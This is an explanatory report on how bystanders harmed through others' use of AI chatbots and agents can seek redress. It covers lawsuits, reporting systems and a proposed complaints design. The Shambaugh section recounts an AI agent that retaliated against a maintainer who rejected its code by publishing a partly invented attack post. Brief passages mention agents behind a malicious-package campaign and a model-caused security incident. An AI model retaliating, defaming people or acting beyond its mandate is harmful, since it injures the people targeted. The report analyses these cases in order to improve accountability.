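OpenAI argues that chatbot conversations deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games, according to McIntyre. If a court made OpenAI pay whenever an answer helped a criminal, the company might stop discussing crime, weapons or poison with novelists and worried parents. The widow suing over the Florida State shooting replies that free speech can't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

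Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that, in a case about a teenage user's death, a judge let most of the claims against Character.AI proceed and rejected its argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. That was an early ruling by one trial judge, so it doesn't bind the courts hearing the cases against OpenAI. The First Amendment defence seems weaker against a claim that the company ignored a report and left a stalker's account open, because the victim would be complaining about what staff failed to do, not only about what the chatbot wrote.

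### The suits brought for other people's victims

The table compares the main suits over physical attacks or threats. "None described" means the published accounts of the case don't mention anyone outside OpenAI reporting the user before the main harm.

| Case | Who is suing? | Outside report before the harm? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doe | The woman allegedly stalked | Yes, before the explicit threats | Order for suspension and logs in April, no later ruling found |
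| Adams | The victim's estate | None described | Part of a coordinated group in California |
| Florida State University | A victim's widow and a survivor, separately | None described | OpenAI has asked for dismissal of the widow's suit |
| Tumbler Ridge | Families, survivors, the province and the school district | None described, but staff raised concerns | OpenAI has asked for dismissal, release of chats ordered |
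| Gates | The husband and alleged target | None described | Filed on 5 November |

The estate of **Suzanne Adams** filed the first suit to connect a chatbot to a homicide, according to Collins and colleagues. It is suing OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and 20 unnamed employees and investors. The estate alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week and that Altman overrode objections from the safety team. OpenAI did not address the merits of these claims when the estate sued. The case later joined about a dozen others in the California state courts, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

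The estate of Adams's son, who killed her, has brought a separate case in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because of the similar state suit. He refused on 13 April 2026, partly because claims about violence against another person and claims about suicide could have different outcomes, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. The plaintiff's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists this as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but Seeborg didn't rule on whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

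**Florida State University.** The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two men killed in the shooting, sued in May 2026. Her lawyers say ChatGPT failed to flag or escalate conversations about mass shootings and when the student union was busiest (Jones, Reuters). OpenAI says it could not have known about the attack in advance and denies that the law required it to give a warning that might have stopped the gunman (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Without an earlier report, the widow has to show that OpenAI should have recognised the danger from the chats alone. She must also prove that the chats were a "substantial factor" in the shooting (her complaint, quoted by CyberScoop), which will be difficult if the gunman could easily have found the same facts elsewhere.

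In August, a survivor of the FSU shooting filed another federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida has also sued OpenAI and Altman, and a federal judge returned that case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

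By November, OpenAI faced 41 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia's premier blamed 30 new claims in September on OpenAI withdrawing from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). These plaintiffs have stronger evidence than the Florida widow that OpenAI knew of the danger, because its employees had wanted to alert the police. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected that advice (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). An internal warning like this can prove as much as a bystander's report, but victims may not learn about it until an employee talks to a journalist or a court orders the company to release its records.

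James Gates, the husband who survived the alleged poisoning plot, is suing OpenAI and Altman on nine legal claims, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). *Замах на вбивство через ChatGPT* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that he wants compensation and an order requiring ChatGPT to detect plans for violence against other people. He will have to prove there was a plot. He could do so even though prosecutors lacked sufficient evidence, because a civil court requires him to show only that the plot more likely than not existed.

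Women whom Grok users allegedly depicted in sexual deepfakes have also filed a proposed class action against Grok's maker, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In September a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

### When a chatbot makes false accusations

Defamation law may seem better suited to bystanders because the person harmed by a false statement is rarely the one who requested it. That person must prove that the statement was false, that it reached someone else and that the company was at fault. To prove fault, an ordinary person usually needs to show only carelessness. A public figure must show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, so telling the company about the error can be crucial.

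| Case | Did the person notify the company first? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | No | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | It says it tried Google's tools | Undecided at the end of 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Yes, by his account, in August 2024 | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Yes, by his account, from 2023 | Google asked for dismissal in November 2025 |

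In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it falsely answered that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist found that this was untrue and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, but a Georgia judge ruled for the company on several independent grounds. A reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no loss. He also hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law.

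Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has evidence of harm, which Walters lacked. It says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI-written search summaries falsely linked the company to a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. The company says it couldn't remove the claims with Google's tools, so it sued in March 2025. If Google kept publishing the claims after the company tried to correct them, that helps to show Google was careless.

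Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he told Meta in August 2024 that its chatbot was falsely claiming he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He says the claims continued until he sued the following April. Meta settled, apologised publicly and made him an adviser on political bias. He had a large online following, so it's unclear how much his early notice contributed to the settlement.

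Starbuck then sued Google, saying that its models had falsely accused him of sexual crimes and that he had complained repeatedly. Google replied that it had dealt with many of the errors in 2023 and that he hadn't identified anyone the answers had misled. If he sent Google the exact false statements and its models kept repeating them, he would have good evidence that Google knew about them. He would still have to prove that someone else had seen the statements.

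The woman with the fake psychological report has a weaker defamation claim against OpenAI than against her former partner, who sent the report to her employer. ChatGPT gave the text only to him, and he may have supplied the accusations. But the ruling in *Walters* might not protect OpenAI completely, because the journalist in that case had seen ChatGPT's warnings, which an employer who receives a PDF does not see.

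### Would liability improve the reporting channels?

A company has a reason to read reports of harm if ignoring one can cost it millions of dollars. Copyright law shows that the threat of liability can work. In the experiment described earlier, X removed the nude pictures reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as non-consensual nudity. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Eugene Volokh argues for a similar approach to defamation by chatbots, where a company that learns of a specific false statement should take reasonable steps to block it.

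Companies may also remove too much. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that nearly 30% of the copyright takedown requests it examined were of questionable validity. An AI company afraid of being sued might ban everyone who is accused, including stalking victims whose stalkers reported them first.

A company could also decide that knowing less is safer. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which established that Section 230 applies even after a complaint, a federal appeals court warned that liability based on notice would discourage companies from looking for harmful material themselves. *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (Lemley and Tangri, 2003) describes a real example from patent law, where higher damages for knowingly infringing a patent encouraged companies not to read patents at all.

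Companies also have a reason to promise as little as possible. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles with nude pictures of her. She reported them, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them taken down, but they stayed up for about two more months. The appeals court held that Section 230 blocked her negligence claim but that she might be able to sue over the broken promise. The judges added that Yahoo could avoid such liability by making clear that it wasn't promising anything. OpenAI's vague replies may partly reflect advice to avoid making promises, although nothing published confirms it.

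Whether the courts can make a company act depends heavily on the exact legal rule. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose bystanders could report ten serious cases a year, a good abuse team would prevent eight of them, and each case the company failed to prevent would cost it $2 million in court.

| What the company does | Annual cost if it is liable only for what it actually knew | Annual cost if it is also liable for what a reasonable channel would have told it |
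|---|---|---|
| Spends $5 million on a good team | $9 million | $9 million |
| Spends $0.5 million on an inbox it neglects | $20.5 million | $20.5 million |
| Accepts no reports | $0 | $20 million |

Having no inbox for reports is the cheapest choice for a company that is responsible only for what it actually knew. If it is also responsible for what it should have known, having a good team to handle reports is cheapest. Real AI companies can't avoid knowledge so easily, because their own software already flags dangerous chats and employees may later testify about them.

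A legal duty to warn potential victims may also increase violence. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared US states and estimated that laws imposing this duty on therapists increased homicides by about 5%. Edwards suggests that patients may hide violent thoughts, or that therapists may avoid dangerous patients. Homicide rates change for many other reasons, so one study of state laws can't settle the question. The risk is also smaller when a victim has already reported someone, because the company can investigate her complaint without encouraging other users to hide their thoughts.

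## Where are the gaps, and what would close them?

A lawsuit can get a bystander most of what she might want, but few people can afford one. Each of the cheaper routes achieves less. The table compares all six routes on the five results that a person reporting may want.

| Route | Account action | Content removed | Warning or protection | Model fix | Public record or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
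| Company forms | Possible, with no deadline | Shared links and some images | Police referral, if staff see an imminent risk | Possible | No |
| Platform takedown | Only for the account that posted the material | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vulnerability disclosure | No | No | No | Yes, but rarely for harmful content | The flaw may become public |
| Incident databases | No | No | No | No known case | A record, usually after press coverage |
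| Public authorities | Rarely | Sometimes, as in Australia | From the police, rarely from regulators | Only by enforcing a rule the company broke | Fines, which go to the state |
| Courts | Yes | Yes | Restraining orders and access to chat logs | Possible | Yes |

Every column has something in it, but victims of private harassment still lack three things they often need.

Nobody is required to act urgently against the account of a person who uses text from private chats to harass someone. US platforms have 48 hours to remove an intimate image, but that deadline only helps when there is content to remove. In November 2025, Doe asked OpenAI to ban her former boyfriend, and it suspended his accounts in April 2026.

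Warning the person in danger is also optional, since no settled rule requires it. A company that reads a plan to hurt a named woman may call the police, and the police may visit her, but the company may not know how to reach her itself.

Victims also need a reply that explains the company's decision. A woman who reports an abusive document may get only an automatic receipt. If she doesn't know whether the company found the account, she can't tell whether to send more evidence, try another company or give up.

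In some cases a victim can't even choose a row of the table, because no company or person is visibly responsible for the system.

### Who could Scott Shambaugh complain to?

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. It then searched the internet for information on him and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Shambaugh (2026) says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that some of the post's details were invented.

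| Possible contact | What they could do | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Post a correction | Nobody could make it comply |
| Its operator | Shut it down | Nobody knew who that was |
| GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the account and the post | Remove the post or suspend the account | It might not know the operator's name |
| The companies supplying the models | Suspend the operator's account | Outsiders didn't know which companies they were |
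| OpenClaw's developers | Change the software | They couldn't switch off installed copies |
| A court | Order GitHub to disclose what it knew | Slow and expensive, and perhaps only an email address at the end |

GitHub was the most promising contact. It bans libellous and defamatory content, so he could have asked it to take the post down. GitHub's current terms, which took effect in April 2026, after the attack, require a human to set up every automated account, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does, but a real name is optional on a free account.

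Shambaugh relied mainly on publicity. He wrote about what had happened and asked the owner to get in touch. The blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that the profile of the account that attacked him was full of crab and lobster emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw. A reader showed Shambaugh how to analyse the account's activity, and he found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that software was running the account, but it didn't identify the owner.

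The post did some damage in the meantime. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and had to apologise for attributing quotations to him that an AI tool had made up.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They said they had set up the agent as a social experiment, hadn't told it to attack anyone and hadn't read the post before it appeared. When the agent reported that people were criticising it, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without being told to attack him, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep its account online as a public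 record. The account soon became inactive.

He got a better result than most bystanders, but he immediately recognised the author as an AI agent and had hours to spend on a reply that day. Someone without an audience might never have heard from the operator. The operator is still anonymous, which makes a defamation suit difficult. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) says that whether a bot can insult a human seemed a rather hypothetical question three years earlier, and that the law has only begun to deal with it. In November 2026 the researcher Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

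Even large companies' agents can be hard to trace. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were behind a May campaign that flooded RubyGems, a public code repository, with malicious packages (Johnson, 2026, *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems*). Anthropic disclosed in July that one of its models had caused a security incident, and *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) describes how an outsider worked out which software package the model had uploaded. The repositories in both cases have technical staff and detailed logs, which a person receiving abusive emails lacks.

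### Why a downloaded model leaves no account to suspend

An agent consists of a model, which produces the text, and software that decides when to call the model and carries out actions such as posting. People can run the software at home and rent the model from a company. The company then has a customer account, and usually logs, that it can match to a complaint. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent did, but each could have suspended the operator's account.

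If the operator also downloads the model, no other company holds an account for its use. The prompts and answers stay on the operator's computer, so the developer has no logs to search. The developer also can't turn the model off. It can add safeguards to the next version, but it can't change the copies people already have, and users can often retrain those copies to remove their safeguards.

The victim then has to find another company that the harasser depends on. An email provider can close his mailbox, and a social network can remove his posts. A site that distributes models can delete one made to produce nude pictures of a particular woman, though copies already downloaded will still work. Police can seize the computer if they know whose it is. These steps can prevent some of the harm, but reporting him to the developer won't stop him from generating more.

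### Could someone trace the agent back to its owner?

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable. Platforms would have to enforce these rules. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls knowing which human is responsible for an agent "thin" identity. A bystander needs only this, and not what the paper calls "thick" identity, which would let the law hold the AI itself liable. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of AI agents, the US standards agency NIST made agent identity one of the priorities of a programme it announced in February 2026.

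Few agents currently identify themselves well. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the public documentation for 30 leading agents as of the end of 2025:

- 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI
- seven published stable technical identifiers that websites could use to recognise them
- six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser
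- one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests so that a website could verify where they came from

A website can use a signature to confirm that OpenAI's product sent a request, but not to identify which customer gave the instructions. A useful minimum would be a public contact button on every agent's account that forwards complaints to the operator without revealing the operator's name. The host would keep a verified address for the operator. This proposal is an inference from the Shambaugh case and goes a little further than GitHub's rule. It would work for careless operators, but malicious ones would not label their agents.

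Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace agents that carry no label:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a unique code in something the agent will read.
2. It records when the agent read the text.
3. It asks AI companies to search their logs from around that time for the code.
4. A company that finds the code identifies the account, and can then warn or suspend the operator.

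This might have worked on MJ Rathbun. Its operator had set it to check GitHub regularly for mentions, so it would probably have read a reply containing a code, and one of the companies would then have had that code in its logs. It wouldn't have worked if the agent was using a downloaded model at the time.

A malicious operator could rewrite all incoming text to remove codes, so Chocron and colleagues also tested signals based on meaning, such as an unusual combination of a caller's mood and topics. In simulated conversations with five signals each, their system found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. The share it found fell to 83.1% when the operator's software rephrased everything, and to 19.2% when the software was given the list of possible signals and rewrote them.

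Even a 1.5% false-match rate would flag 1,500 innocent conversations if 100,000 were under way at the time. Chocron and colleagues cut the rate to 0.2% by using nine signals and a stricter threshold, but that would still flag 200 innocent conversations, and the system found only 79% of the marked ones. They recommend that a company review every match before acting on it. Their method also needs an agent that is still active, so it can't trace a single PDF that someone emailed last week.

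### Reporting systems for products and medicines

Other industries have dealt with a similar problem for years, since people often can't prove what hurt them and the manufacturer has most of the information. Since 2011, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has run SaferProducts.gov, a public database of reports about dangerous products. It works like this:

1. Anyone who knows about an injury, or a risk of one, can file a report, even about a product that someone else bought. It must include eight items, such as the product, its maker, the harm and the reporter's contact details.
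2. The Commission sends the report to the maker, within five business days if practicable. It withholds the reporter's name unless she agrees to share it.
3. The maker can comment, ask the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential or argue that the report is materially inaccurate.
4. The Commission normally publishes the report ten business days after sending it to the maker, along with any comment the maker wants to make public. A claim that the report is inaccurate can add five days.

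A report can therefore become public in about three weeks without a journalist or a lawsuit, whereas Doe's case took 148 days to reach the OECD's monitor. The right to comment also gives the maker a reason to read the report.

But SaferProducts.gov would not suit Doe without changes. Reports must name the manufacturer, which many bystanders can't do. A report about a heater rarely accuses a private person of a crime, so an AI version would have to keep the harasser's name out of the public record. It is also hard to check claims that a report is inaccurate. In 2012 a federal judge stopped the Commission from publishing a report that linked a product to a child's death, because he found it misleading. And the Commission doesn't decide what the manufacturer owes the person who filed a report.

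The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from medicines. A usable report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a bad reaction. The reporter doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the reaction. Patients and doctors report voluntarily, but if they tell the manufacturer about a serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 days. An AI company has no comparable duty to pass on a message like Doe's.

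The FDA receives roughly two million reports a year, yet most side effects never reach a system like this. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Suppose a regulator has 600 reports of one reaction. The true number of cases would be:

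- at 82% under-reporting: 600 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 3,300
- at 94%: 600 ÷ 0.06 = 10,000
- at 98%: 600 ÷ 0.02 = 30,000

The reports can still alert the FDA to a danger nobody suspected, but they can't show how common it is. AI companies' figures on abuse notices wouldn't show how common abuse is either.

### A minimum design

A reporting channel for bystanders needs at least eight parts. Some already exist elsewhere, researchers have proposed others, and the rest are inferred from the cases where reports failed.

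| Part | Minimum rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Anyone can report without an account, a link or the name of the product | Longpre and colleagues' form accepts "unknown" as the system |
| Matching | Staff search by identifier, then by wording, then by the victim's name | Adapted from Chocron and colleagues' search of company logs |
| Urgent queue | A trained person reads reports of danger within four hours | Inference |
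| Intermediaries | Approved victims' organisations get priority and a named contact | EU trusted flaggers, extended by inference to private chats |
| Reply | A case number at once, and a decision with reasons within 14 days | EU notice rules, with an inferred deadline |
| Retaliation | The company hides the source and asks about safety before it acts | Inference |
| Appeal | A second reviewer for the reported user and for the reporter | EU rules for platforms, and Cattell and colleagues' panel for flaws |
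| Statistics | Separate figures for non-users' reports, twice a year | Inference, using Mengesha and colleagues' work on exposure |

When Longpre and colleagues consulted people about their form, those who report problems wanted it to be short, while those who receive reports wanted detail. A company can satisfy both by opening a case with a few facts and asking for more later. The first page could ask what happened, who did it, whether anyone is in danger and how to reach the reporter safely, with space for a file. The woman with the fake psychological report could finish that in ten minutes. She couldn't use Mistral's form because she had no link, or Google's because it was for pictures and she had a PDF.

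Staff would then look for the account, starting with the email addresses and phone numbers she supplied. If those failed, software could search recent answers for distinctive sentences from the document. The sender may have edited it, so the search should use several sentences. Suppose she submits six, each with a 50% chance of surviving his edits unchanged, and the company requires two matches. The chance of finding the chat is:

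1 − 0.5⁶ − 6 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 89%

That assumes he wrote the document with that company's chatbot, the company still has the chat, and his edits to each sentence were independent. The company should search for her name only as a last resort, because other people share it and many of them appear in innocent conversations. It should preserve any matching chats before the user can delete them.

**Doe's first notice would not have gone into the urgent queue, because it mentioned no threat of violence.** With a case number, she could have moved it there as soon as the threats became explicit. The form should ask about specific signs of danger, such as threats, weapons or visits to the person's home, because frightened people and angry people will both tick a box marked "urgent". If a reviewer finds a plan to hurt the person who filed the report, the company should warn her through the contact she gave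 and call the police. If nobody has reported the user, the police may be the only people who can find the intended victim.

Domestic-violence organisations could help victims collect evidence and judge whether a report might provoke an attack. A company could also safely tell an experienced caseworker more than it would tell a stranger. This would fail if victims had to report through an organisation, since charities are often overstretched and some victims don't want to contact one. Companies shouldn't choose the organisations, because they might drop the ones that complain most. A regulator could approve the organisations instead, as in the EU.

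**The reasons a company gives can reveal too much.** Suppose a stalker sends in a letter his former partner wrote and asks whether ChatGPT produced it. Even "we found the account" would tell him something about her. The company should therefore confirm a match only when it finds a violation, and otherwise say that it found no violation connected with the document. An honest victim who gets that reply can't tell whether she contacted the wrong company or her report was rejected, but the company could tell an approved organisation which it was. It is probably worth giving some victims a less informative reply to avoid helping stalkers.

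Hiding the reporter's name won't always protect her, because the user may still guess who complained. Before banning the user, the company should ask the reporter whether a ban could put her at risk. It should also let her choose the timing, unless someone is in immediate danger. It could start with a less visible measure, such as blocking further documents about her.

The reported user should learn which rule he broke and which of his messages broke it, but not who complained. A reviewer who wasn't involved in the first decision should hear his appeal. In urgent cases the suspension would continue during the appeal, with a decision due within a week. The reporter also needs a way to appeal, because a reviewer may have missed something she can explain.

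Twice a year, the company would publish the number of reports from non-users, the share it matched to an account, the share that led to action, and the results of appeals. It should also publish response times, including the slowest tenth as well as the median. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a count of incidents combines how often people report, how widely they use a system and how often it causes harm. Publishing the total number of conversations alongside the reports would help to separate how widely a system is used from how often it causes harm, though under-reporting would remain. Outsiders could also check the figures by submitting test reports.

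### Objections

Staff would be the main cost. Suppose a large company receives 1,000 reports a day from non-users and each takes half an hour:

- work per day: 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 hours
- reviewers on duty, at six hours of casework each: 500 ÷ 6 ≈ 83
- reviewers employed, to cover weekends: 83 × 7 ÷ 5 ≈ 117
- annual cost at $120,000 each: about $14 million

No company publishes how many reports it gets from people harmed by others' use of its AI, so the figures here are invented. A company with enough users to attract 1,000 reports a day can probably afford a team to handle them, and one that receives two a day would need an hour of somebody's time each day.

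A more serious objection is that the design lets a stranger get a company to search private chats. A search for one woman's name is more intrusive than OpenAI's existing scans for signs of violence, and a government could try to use the same tool to find its critics. Chocron and colleagues would limit tracing requests to authorised bodies, keep the search inside the company and record each request for auditors. A company running a bystander channel can't limit who reports, but it can adopt the other two safeguards and require a second employee to approve any search by name. Reviewers should see only the matching conversations, and the reporter shouldn't see any. Even then, reviewers would read some innocent people's chats while looking for the harasser's, which is a real drawback.

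Making reporting easier would also increase malicious reports. The best protection is to match the action to the evidence. An unsupported accusation would justify preserving and reviewing the chats, a matching document might justify a temporary restriction, and only the chats or equally strong evidence would justify a ban. A stalker who reports his victim would then usually achieve nothing, though careful reviewers would still make some mistakes.

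*Small developers* can't have someone on duty all night to read urgent reports. They could share an intake service that sorts reports and phones a developer only about the urgent ones. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does something similar for manufacturers, which only have to receive a notice and decide whether to respond. A student who publishes a model for others to download has no user accounts to search, so people can reasonably ask only for a contact address and a willingness to fix flaws in the next version.

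### One report from start to finish

Suppose the woman with the fake psychological report uses this channel. On Monday she fills in one form, attaches the PDF, selects "unknown" as the product and sends it to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She enters her former partner's email address and lists her sister's phone number as a safe contact. She reports no threats. Within a minute she receives a case number from each company.

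The email address matches no account at any of the companies. On Tuesday, OpenAI's software finds four of her six sentences in an answer from the previous Thursday and preserves the conversation. On Wednesday afternoon, while the case is still waiting for a reviewer, her former partner texts her, "I know what time you finish." She adds the message to her case, and the case moves to the urgent queue.

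A reviewer reads the chats two hours later. The man had asked for "something official" that would get the woman fired, and the next day he had asked how to find out when a particular office closes. The reviewer calls the woman at her sister's number, warns her that he may be planning to approach her at work, and asks whether suspending his account now could make things worse. The woman asks for three hours to get to her sister's house. OpenAI contacts the police in the meantime and suspends his account that evening, citing its rule against harassment.

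On Friday he appeals, saying the document was a private joke and his questions about the office had nothing to do with her. The second reviewer upholds the ban because he had named her employer in the same conversation. OpenAI sends the woman its decision the following Monday, a week after her report. It confirms that its chatbot produced the document and that the user broke the rules, but it doesn't quote his chats. Anthropic and Google tell her they found no violation connected with the PDF.

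She shows OpenAI's decision to her employer, who deletes the assessment. A month later another arrives, written with a model that her former partner has downloaded. OpenAI can't do anything about it, and there is no other company she can report it to. But her employer recognises it at once and forwards it to the police officer already handling the case.
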